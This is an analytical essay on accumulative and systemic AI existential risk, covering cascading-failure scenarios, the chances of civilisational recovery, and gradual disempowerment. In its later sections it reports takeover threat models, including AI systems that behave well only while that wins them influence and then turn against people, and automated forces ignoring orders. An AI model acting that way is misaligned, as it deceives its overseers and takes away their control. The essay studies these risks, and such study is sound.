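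Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive view by quoting Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that he understood a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. But Ord also leaves room for slow causes. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes passages on climate change from *The Precipice* in which he dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. That point can come at the end of a long process, so an accumulative catastrophe can also have a decisive moment.

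Humanity could lose its prospects before the shock that triggers the collapse. This would happen if resilience had fallen so low that some ordinary shock was bound to destroy society, and nobody could still restore that resilience. Kasirzadeh's distinction is more useful as one between two causes, a single very powerful system and many limited systems.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also does not match the one between existential and systemic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones.

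### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040, when AI assistants, agents and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda are so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens constantly, and many people censor themselves.

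The economy is also in poor shape. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems. AI trading programs react to one another so fast that markets have become unstable.

Society is still working when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets collapse, and the economic losses lead to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems become serious in the turmoil and disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into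 larger wars, and some combatants may use AI without legal limits.

The trigger in this scenario is a deliberate attack, which Kasirzadeh calls "orchestrated" without saying who is behind it. An accident could not easily replace it. An overload in North America can't reach Europe, because no power line joins them. An accident could black out three continents at once only if all three were exposed to the same problem, for example if their grid operators had installed the same faulty control software. The scenario therefore combines a long, unintended decline with a planned attack.

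Kasirzadeh also doesn't say how long the blackouts last, or whether the attackers destroy equipment or only switch it off. Engineers can restart an intact grid within days, but if attackers wrecked hundreds of large transformers, some regions could lack reliable power for years, and food and water would become the main problem.

The engineered pathogens could directly kill more people than anything else in the background to Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they play no part in the events after the attack. The scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but not a certainty.

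### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument that AI could cause a catastrophic one into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

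Bales starts from several assumptions about the coming decades. Power remains divided among many governments, companies and other human institutions. Change speeds up, but people can keep pace if they use AI tools and build more flexible institutions. AI agents become common, but none has limitless ambitions like the paperclip maximiser's. AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, scientific research and the armed forces.

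Bales does not defend these assumptions, and asks only what would follow if they were true. The assumptions describe the starting conditions, and the crisis may later make them false. Their main effect is to rule out, at the start, the usual scenario in which one superhuman agent quickly seizes control.

The first claim has the most evidence. The harms Bales lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, falling wages and the concentration of wealth and power. To illustrate their scale, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. In February 2025, Bales called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary, but that was well before the Financial Stability Board's warning about cyber risk.

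Bales's main argument for the second claim is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. This could happen in four ways.

Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Bales draws here on Peter Turchin, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that as inequality grows, more people compete to join the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state.

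Responding to one harm also uses staff, money and attention that another may need. At the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. Repeated disasters can wear people out until they no longer use their resources well.

Rich people may be slow to act because they can buy protection. If an AI failure closes a public hospital, for example, they can go to a private one. Disinformation can also make it hard for people to agree on what the problem is, let alone on a solution.

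All four are plausible, but harms can interact strongly without causing a catastrophe. Suppose cyberattacks and disinformation would each do 10 units of damage on their own. If disinformation slows the response to the cyberattacks so much that they do 25 units, the total rises from 20 to 35, which could still be far too little to threaten civilisation.

The third claim therefore needs separate support, and on this point Bales's account differs from Kasirzadeh's. Bales describes three main routes to existential catastrophe, none of which depends on failing power grids, hunger or lost infrastructure. In the first, a few people, companies or countries gain extreme power and keep it. In the second, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they cannot take them back, which could happen without a collapse. In the third, AI systems seize control of a society that is too weak and divided to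 resist. Bales argues that a takeover would be easier in these conditions, because AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would find it harder to organise a defence.

Bales regards the two papers as complementary, and they do support each other on how AI harms could erode society's ability to cope. But Bales's paper gives little support to the idea that this erosion would end in a general breakdown of essential services.

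Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study. Bales deliberately leaves out effects that would reduce the harm. For instance, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and AI might help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Bales compares this to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail. This approach is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

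### The links in the chain

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. For example, an impressive demonstration of AI hacking may show that a large attack is possible, but it is very little evidence of whether a country could restore its power supply afterwards.

A simplified version of their chain has five links.

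| Link | In the perfect storm | What experience shows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | Attack on power grids on three continents | Serious failures are common, but none has matched this one |
| Global spread | Market collapse and unrest | Financial crises and pandemics have spread worldwide, while blackouts have stayed within connected grids |
| Failed intervention | Distrust and national emergencies prevent a joint response | Responses have often been late or clumsy, but they have contained past failures |
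| Collapse | Essential services fail and wars spread | No modern global example |
| No recovery | A possibility | No global example |

The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first link multiplied by the chance of each later link, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a serious initial failure is certain this century. If each of the other four links then has a 10% chance, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 50% chance, it is 1 in 16. The estimate depends mostly on the later links, for which there is the least evidence.

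Splitting an argument into links can also make the risk look too small. The accumulative hypothesis implies that the same weakness makes several links more likely together. Society might, for example, be equally likely to be strong or weak when the failure occurs. If it is strong, global spread, failed intervention and collapse each have a 5% chance once the previous link has happened. If it is weak, each has a 50% chance. Someone who estimated each link separately would use the average, 27.5%, for all three and multiply them to get a risk of about 2%. The correct answer is about 6%, almost all of it from the case where society is weak.

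Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that safeguards may fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information.

This matters most for the third link. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society may still have equipment and experts but be unable to get them where they are needed. An attack of the kind Kasirzadeh describes might leave plenty of engineers alive and spare parts in warehouses, but fuel shortages and dead telephones could stop the engineers from getting the parts. Communications failures then delay repairs, which makes those failures worse.

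Turning off the AI that started a chain of failures might not stop it. Shutting down the attacking program might prevent further attacks, but it wouldn't restart a power station or calm a financial market.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against reading too much into cascade models such as the one by Buldyrev and colleagues. Applying such a model to real infrastructure would require knowing which services depend on each other and what backups they have.

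Kasirzadeh accepts that much of this work remains to be done and that researchers are still unsure how different feedbacks would combine. She proposes computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. She also raises the objection that a model of many interacting harms is too complex to be useful, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to the interactions that need monitoring. Her reply is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a story with many interacting parts can be made to fit almost any outcome.

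Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulating AI harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is much easier to support because it doesn't require the last step, from catastrophe to existential catastrophe.

### Past collapses and global connections

Civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that today's world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

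The pandemic supports the second link because it is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly and widely. It is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent. Governments, power supplies and food systems kept working even at its worst, and trade and travel later resumed. If anything, the pandemic suggests that a highly connected world can recover from a severe global shock. The connections that spread the virus also let scientists share data and manufacturers ship vaccines.

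Global connection does support a different argument that a collapse would be permanent, though Kasirzadeh does not spell it out. When earlier civilisations collapsed, people elsewhere were largely unaffected. They kept their crops, tools and knowledge, and could trade with the survivors or move into the area. A collapse that reached every country would leave no outsiders to provide the kind of help that eased recent systemic failures.

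This argument removes one reason to expect recovery, but survivors might still recover without outside help. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, describe a permanent collapse as possible but extremely unlikely.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's contain only reinforcing feedback. In them, each harm makes the next worse, and the public does little to stop it. Jedlička makes the same objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment.

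History suggests that people do react when technology threatens their work. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand limits on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

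Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, for instance, and China's government can intervene more directly. On this view, resilience would not decline everywhere at once. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause enough political upheaval to redirect or halt its development, and calls this a "social singularity".

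The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. She includes partial recoveries, and she describes society's capacity to correct itself as weakening over time, which implies that it worked at first. People in her account also resist surveillance and riot after the blackouts. But governments respond to the resistance with more surveillance, and the riots deepen the crisis. Public anger never leads to an effective law or ban, so Jedlička's main point stands.

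The best reply comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, though she was not answering Jedlička. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), she models accumulative risk on financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules. The system kept absorbing shocks until it reached a tipping point, and by then the weakness was widespread.

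The invented model of resilience shows how strong this effect could be. If resilience fell from 100 to 50 over 25 years, there would be about a 96% chance that no shock exceeded it in that time. Society would lose half its protection, probably without a disaster that gave most people a reason to protest.

Vredenburgh gives a further reason why caution might fail, based on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A regulator who looks at one new use of AI at a time will usually find that it brings clear benefits and adds very little risk. Suppose 1,000 such uses each add an independent 0.01% chance of disaster. Each looks reasonable to approve, but together they create a risk of nearly 10%. To catch this, the regulator would have to consider the decisions together, which the precautionary principle does not itself require.

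Vredenburgh's argument works well for weaknesses that are hard to see. Thousands of firms might come to rely on one model without knowing it, while their employees gradually forget how to do the work by hand. The argument works much less well for the perfect storm, because people would notice the loss of 40% of jobs, constant surveillance and widespread fake recordings long before any blackout. It is hard to believe that they would tolerate all of this for years. An accumulative scenario would need fewer visible harms and more hidden dependence than Kasirzadeh's to withstand Jedlička's objection.

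Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have widely used stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh calls for similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. These could reveal hidden weaknesses and give people a reason to act before a disaster happens.

Jedlička concedes that resistance might not lead to safety. The outcome of a major conflict over AI would be impossible to predict, and a government that crushed its opponents could strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may partly have been lucky. A bitter struggle over AI could use up the trust and resources a society needs in an emergency. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that decline would be smooth and unopposed, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome.

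### Undirected cascades and hostile agents

Those who focus on AI takeover have a separate reason to doubt that a chain of failures would be existential. A hostile and highly capable AI could hunt for survivors and stop them from making repairs, whereas a cascade has no aim and only damages whatever depends on the thing that has just failed.

A cascade may also destroy the connections through which it spreads. Once banks have stopped lending to one another, the next default has fewer ways to spread. A region that disconnects from a failing grid may save its own supply, and a village that grows its own food may be barely affected when a distant market closes. But a hostile agent could look for new routes when old ones closed. In Kasirzadeh's account of the paperclip maximiser, every resource the machine acquires makes it more capable and reduces the chance that anyone can intervene.

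The difference is greatest for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why none of them could adapt. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities each have only a 1% chance of surviving a cascade, independently of one another. On average ten survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose a hostile agent pursues the surviving communities and has a 50% chance each year of finding and destroying each one. After ten years, the chance that any are left is about 1%.

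These numbers depend on the communities' chances being independent. A severe nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic could threaten all the communities in the same way, and so pose some of the same danger as a hostile agent that sought them out. A power failure or a market crash is much less able to do this because its direct effects vary so widely from place to place.

The argument is weaker against unrecoverable collapse, which doesn't require everyone to die. Repairs can fail without sabotage, because engineers may lack parts that only a few factories in the world can make, or the fuel to deliver them. Without an enemy, survivors have more time and freedom to experiment, which should improve their chances, but they may still not have what they need.

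A real crisis might also involve both processes. The attackers in the perfect storm could strike again each time engineers restarted a grid. Bales suggests that a hostile AI that could not defeat a well-organised society might defeat one already in disorder. In a war, armies bomb power stations and bridges, then bomb them again after repairs. People begin to block recovery deliberately at the war stage of Kasirzadeh's scenario, so this may well be the most dangerous stage. It is also among the least explained, since she covers the step from blackouts and riots to large-scale war in only a few sentences.

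## Could civilisation recover from a collapse?

A global collapse is also an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. Humanity might recover from one collapse but not from another that killed the same number of people, and the people living through either one might not be able to tell whether recovery would follow.

Arguments about recovery rely on evidence from smaller disasters, models of food production and guesses about what survivors would need. They also depend on what counts as recovery. Population would probably recover more easily than industry, and a society could regain all of today's technology and still be a permanent tyranny.

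### Would anyone survive?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation. By collapse she meant that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power and government, stop working at the same time for more than six months. She considered three cases.

| Share of people killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
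|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

These judgments are compatible with enormous loss of life. Rodriguez doubted that the mildest case, with 4 billion survivors, would cause civilisation to collapse everywhere. If it did, she expected violent competition for food and water to reduce the survivors to between 10 million and 100 million.

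She expects some people to survive mainly because they would be scattered. A drought or disease outbreak that killed one group would probably miss another on a different continent. She worked out the chance of extinction if 8 million people survived the initial disaster and each group of survivors had a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others.

| How the survivors are grouped | Chance that every group dies out |
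|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez found it implausible that a group of 100,000 people would have a 99% chance of dying out, which makes the last two figures less alarming. She acknowledged that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. If there were a 5% chance of a lasting change that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

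Rodriguez assumed that the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth was 100 to 1,000 people, and thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Arnscheidt and colleagues are less confident about such thresholds. Drawing on a 2019 paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, they note that a minimum based on genetics may be much too low, because a small population can also lose the ability to cooperate effectively. A population below the real minimum may keep shrinking until nobody is left, even if the planet is still habitable.

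Survivors would also have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, a term she took from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, when they could live on leftover food, fuel, medicines and tools while learning to farm. She estimated that these supplies would last billions of people several months to a year, but could last hundreds of millions up to a decade or more. She warned that this estimate relied on particularly poor sources.

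A grace period helps only if people can learn fast enough. Well-equipped European explorers, such as those on Franklin's Arctic expedition, died from a lack of local knowledge in places where the inhabitants lived comfortably. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the information that would have saved several such expeditions. People who have only read about hunting seals may still fail to catch one, but between one and two billion subsistence farmers already know how to grow their own food.

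### Food without electricity or industry

If a collapse began with failing power grids, almost everyone would still be alive at the start. Most of the world's skills would survive, but the leftover food would run out sooner than in any of Rodriguez's cases, so much would depend on the next harvests.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if electricity and industry failed worldwide. Possible causes include a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a pandemic so deadly that people stopped going to work, and coordinated cyberattacks, which are the most relevant to AI. The study covers wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat.

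Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator and fitted a statistical model to the yields of each crop around 2010. The model has the form

ln(μ) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …,

where μ is the expected yield per hectare and the x's stand for nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, temperature, moisture and soil. In effect, it compares places that farm with these inputs to places with a similar climate and soil that farm without them. Because of the logarithm, the losses from missing inputs multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40% and losing machinery cut it by 20%, the farmer would be left with 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the original harvest.

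They then reduced the inputs in two phases. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop, and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticide. They can still run their tractors, since the world's stored diesel, equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil, exceeds the 111 million tonnes that farming uses in a year. From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticide are gone, and cattle pull the ploughs and provide the only manure.

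| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most on the most industrialised farmland. Once stocks run out, they fall by about 48% in North America and 44% in Europe, and by as much as 75% in parts of central Europe. In Africa, where many farms use few of these inputs, the average fall is about 26%.

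As a rough estimate, if food production fell by 45% and the number of people it could feed fell in proportion, there would be enough for about 4.4 billion of today's 8 billion people. If the other 3.6 billion died, the toll would be more than four times the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. More people could survive if they ate the maize and soybeans that now go to animals. Fewer would survive if food rotted in one region while another starved, or if frightened governments banned exports.

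Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's food reserves at four to seven months of consumption, or 33% to 58% of a year's supply. Even the lower figure would just cover a shortfall of about 30% in the first year, if people could still move food to where it was needed. A shortfall of about 45% in the second year would exceed what was left. The first year would therefore be the time to save seed, train animals and build carts, while tractors still worked.

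The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable worldwide data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' skills, and they expect most of the factors they left out to increase the losses. For example, most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from large companies, and seed saved from those crops may do badly. An earlier study that assumed a return to pre-industrial yields estimated the loss at 60%. The percentages also refer to yield per hectare, so the total harvest would fall further if people without tractors couldn't work all their land.

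The comparison behind the model may also mislead, because farmers who have never had tractors have tools, animals and habits suited to working without them, while a farmer in Iowa who lost hers in a single season would not. The model also makes at least one prediction that is hard to believe, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. Its figures are best treated as a rough guide to the size of the losses. Even a 60% loss would leave enough food for a very large number of people, so this kind of failure would be far more likely to kill billions than to kill everyone.

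### How quickly could people rebuild?

Societies have recovered from terrible losses. A Happier World, a video channel, gives examples in its summary of the chapter on collapse in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but it did little to hold back Europe's economic and technological development, and the population had recovered two centuries later. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima in 1945, but some trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the city's population returned to its old level within a decade.

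Some recoveries were slower. The city of Rome declined sharply in the fifth century and did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s. A larger problem with all these examples is that much of the world was still functioning. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and no collapse in history killed more than 20% of the world's population.

Population growth is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said that a population grows tenfold in about a century at the fastest rate on record, 2.2% a year in the 1960s. She suggested about 240 years for a farming society, which still implies growth of nearly 1% a year. That looks optimistic compared with Europe after the Black Death. Even if the plague had killed half of all Europeans, recovering in two centuries would mean growing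 by only about 0.35% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes some 660 years. But a delay of a few centuries would not make a collapse existential.

Industry would be harder to recover than farming. A later draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez, 2022), considers a pessimistic case in which people lose both and return to hunting and gathering. Rodriguez is confident that they would invent farming again, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently. She is less sure that they would have another industrial revolution, because that has happened only once.

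Unlike their ancestors, survivors would know that engines and antibiotics were possible, and they would have books, scrap metal to reuse and old machines to take apart. Rodriguez's best guess was that they would need between 100 and 3,700 years to regain modern technology, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. A natural disaster could wipe them out first. She put that risk at 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the human genus has survived, which comes to about 0.4% over 3,700 years. Overall, she put the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%.

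That estimate leaves out most of what is in dispute, because it assumes that people will rebuild unless they go extinct first. It therefore excludes the possibility that a society survives for a million years without building another steam engine, which would be a clear case of unrecoverable collapse. Rodriguez later came to think that stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder and might last for hundreds of thousands of years.

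### Latent risk

Some obstacles to recovery are already building up but do little harm while civilisation is working. These are what Arnscheidt and colleagues call latent risks. A collapse could activate many of them at once, when people would be least able to deal with them.

The depletion of fossil fuel is the standard example of an obstacle to recovery. During the industrial revolution, people used fuel that was fairly easy to reach to gain access to more energy, and they have since burned most of that fuel. Modern mining companies can dig deeper with powerful machines, but survivors without those machines could not. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that without that early boost, stabilising feedbacks might hold a society in its pre-industrial state. For example, if growth were slow, each small gain in output could go to feeding a larger population, leaving nothing to build industry.

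According to A Happier World, humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, but the 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise without accessible coal. Other sources of energy might help. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that during the war in Bosnia, people took engines out of cars and put them in rivers to generate electricity. This shows that people can improvise, but they were using factory-made engines. It is much less certain that a society could make its own engines and steel using only rivers, wood and scrap.

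Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that growing complexity is often irreversible, because firms throw out old equipment and old techniques are lost when experienced workers leave. New computers often can't run old software, and manufacturers can't easily make the old computers because they scrapped the production lines. A country might therefore be unable to go back to the simpler methods it used fifty years earlier.

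Complex supply chains would make recovery harder. Manheim points out that a system that needs all its parts is much less reliable than any single part. Suppose that after a collapse, survivors have a 90% chance of finding or making each thing they need. A workshop that needs three inputs would then have a 73% chance of getting them all, while a factory that needs 50 would have only a 0.5% chance. Firms may not know what they depend on. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

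This is a good reason to expect that survivors couldn't restart a modern car plant, but they could begin with things that need fewer parts, such as ploughs, bicycles and water mills, and use those to make more complicated things. The calculation also assumes that every input is essential, whereas people short of one material often find another. Manheim's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a long and difficult recovery than to expect none.

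The number of survivors also matters. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that when only a few people learn a skill, each generation may copy it a little less well than the one before. Her examples were Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats and Tasmanians who lost the ability to make fire. But the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. Even if no brain surgeons survived, many people would still know that germs cause disease.

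Latent risks can also combine with new disasters. A drought that a rich country could manage by importing food might destroy a small farming community, and climate change would make such droughts harder to survive. Disasters could prevent recovery without any one of them killing everyone, if they came often enough to undo each period of progress.

### Would a recovered society be a good one?

Survivors might rebuild population and technology, which most of this debate treats as recovery, but under a worse political system. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), commented on the video by A Happier World that the chapter finds unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though it can't be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than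 today's.

There is no strong reason to expect survivors who restore electricity to also restore democracy or human rights. Years of violent competition might favour armed groups with strict hierarchies, and their leaders could keep control as the economy grew. But Rodriguez cites research finding that people usually cooperate after disasters, and groups that farmed and traded together might do better than groups that lived by robbery. That research covers people who could expect outside help, so it is weak evidence about a global collapse.

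If a society recovered from a collapse with bad values, the collapse would be existential only if those values became permanent. Harsh political systems have often fallen or changed within a few centuries, and a recovered society would have a very long time to improve. The possibility of bad values therefore raises the existential risk from a collapse only somewhat.

### What would dependence on AI change?

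Dependence on AI can be a latent risk. Forgetting how to plan irrigation does farmers little harm while the software works, but it could be disastrous after a collapse. Manheim warned in 2020 that some farms could lose control of their irrigation if remote servers failed. A dairy farm that kept its records on such servers might not know what supplies it had or needed, and could become unable to feed its cows. He thought this danger was growing but probably not yet critical.

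Recovery would be harder the longer AI had been doing people's jobs before the collapse. Ten years after AI took over a job, many of the people who used to do it would still be alive and could teach others. After fifty years, few would be. The loss would be worst in work that people learn mainly by practice, such as repairing a transformer or delivering a baby, because written instructions are a poor substitute for experience.

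AI could also preserve knowledge. A language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer could help survivors identify an infection, choose a crop or understand a technical manual in a foreign language. It could teach skills that nobody nearby had mastered, which might slow the gradual loss that Rodriguez describes in small groups. But it would make mistakes, and people with no experts to consult would find them hard to spot.

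AI could help survivors rebuild only while they had working computers. AI services run from distant data centres would stop as soon as the power or the network failed, so only copies stored on local computers would be useful. Those computers would gradually wear out. If the survivors began with 100 million computers and 10% of them broke each year, about 2,700 would be left after a century and almost certainly none after two centuries.

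AI would be most useful in the first few decades after a collapse, when people could use it to train teachers and copy essential knowledge onto paper. A society that used AI heavily could be better prepared for a collapse than today's if it also kept printed manuals, simple tools and people with practical skills, but it would probably be worse prepared if it relied on AI to store all its knowledge.

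### How much depends on the chance of recovery?

An invented calculation shows how these arguments affect the overall risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance this century of a cascade of failures that spreads around the world. If it happens, there is a 5% chance that it causes a global collapse, and if civilisation collapses, there is a 10% chance that it never recovers. The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is then

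0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

In the table, the chance of a collapse, with or without recovery, is fixed at 1%, and only the chance that civilisation never recovers varies.

| Chance of no recovery after a collapse | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

Someone who found Rodriguez's 2022 estimates convincing would put the chance of no recovery at 3% or less, and so the overall risk at no more than about 1 in 3,300. Someone who thought that industry could not restart without easily accessible coal might choose 50% or more. Their estimates of the existential risk would differ by a factor of more than 16, even if they agreed about everything AI might do to power grids, markets and governments. The other two numbers matter just as much, since doubling any of the three doubles the result.

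A single figure for the chance of no recovery can also hide large differences between collapses. Suppose nine collapses in ten are fairly mild, with a 1% chance of no recovery, while the tenth is so severe that the chance is 91%. The average is still 10%, but about nine tenths of the existential risk comes from the severe kind. Storing seeds, keeping spare transformers and printing manuals could then greatly reduce the existential risk if they made the worst collapses less severe, even without preventing any.

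## Could people lose control of institutions that keep working?

Humanity could also lose its prospects without any collapse. Power stations, markets and governments might keep running, and the economy might grow faster than ever, while people had less and less say over what these systems were for. If this loss of control became permanent, many writers would call it an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died.

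Whether this loss of control would also be a systemic failure depends on what one thinks the system is for. An economy run by machines for machines could produce record output and still stop providing what people need from it. A blackout or a bank run is obvious, but this kind of failure might not show up in any official statistic.

### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A political campaign can test many messages and keep the ones that win voters over, but nobody can use the same trial and error to help a voter work out which candidate would bring about the society she wants. In his scenario, institutions therefore get much better at hitting targets as AI improves, but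 not at achieving what the targets stand for. Police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in very profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers only convince them that they have.

In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", many people sense that something is wrong. Some countries slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that events have gone off course.

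The second half of Christiano's post describes a more violent scenario. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to gain it. They would stop once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The failures would cascade, but they would also leave people facing capable systems they couldn't get rid of. Christiano also described a version without destruction, in which military leaders one day find that their automated forces ignore an order.

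In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario called the "production web", which depends more on competition between companies than on bad targets. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need. They no longer have human workers or customers to keep alive and content, so they have no business reason to protect people, and they start to do harm. People never manage to agree on when to slow down.

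In a 2024 post, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. This estimate is his personal judgment, and the scenario itself does not support any particular figure.

### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the idea its name and its fullest statement. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

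1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They do so explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
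5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The second and most original claim is that people also influence institutions implicitly, because institutions need their cooperation. Elections are a visible form of control, but a government also has to worry that its soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, a safeguard nobody had to design. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this implicit influence because they have never lived without it. Even the cruellest regimes in history needed people to staff them, which set some limit on how badly they could treat everyone.

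The limit was sometimes very low. Slave economies depended almost entirely on human labour, but the enslaved people had very little influence over them. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work, or at least threaten to. The first two claims are therefore more convincing for modern democracies, where workers can strike and change jobs, than for human history as a whole.

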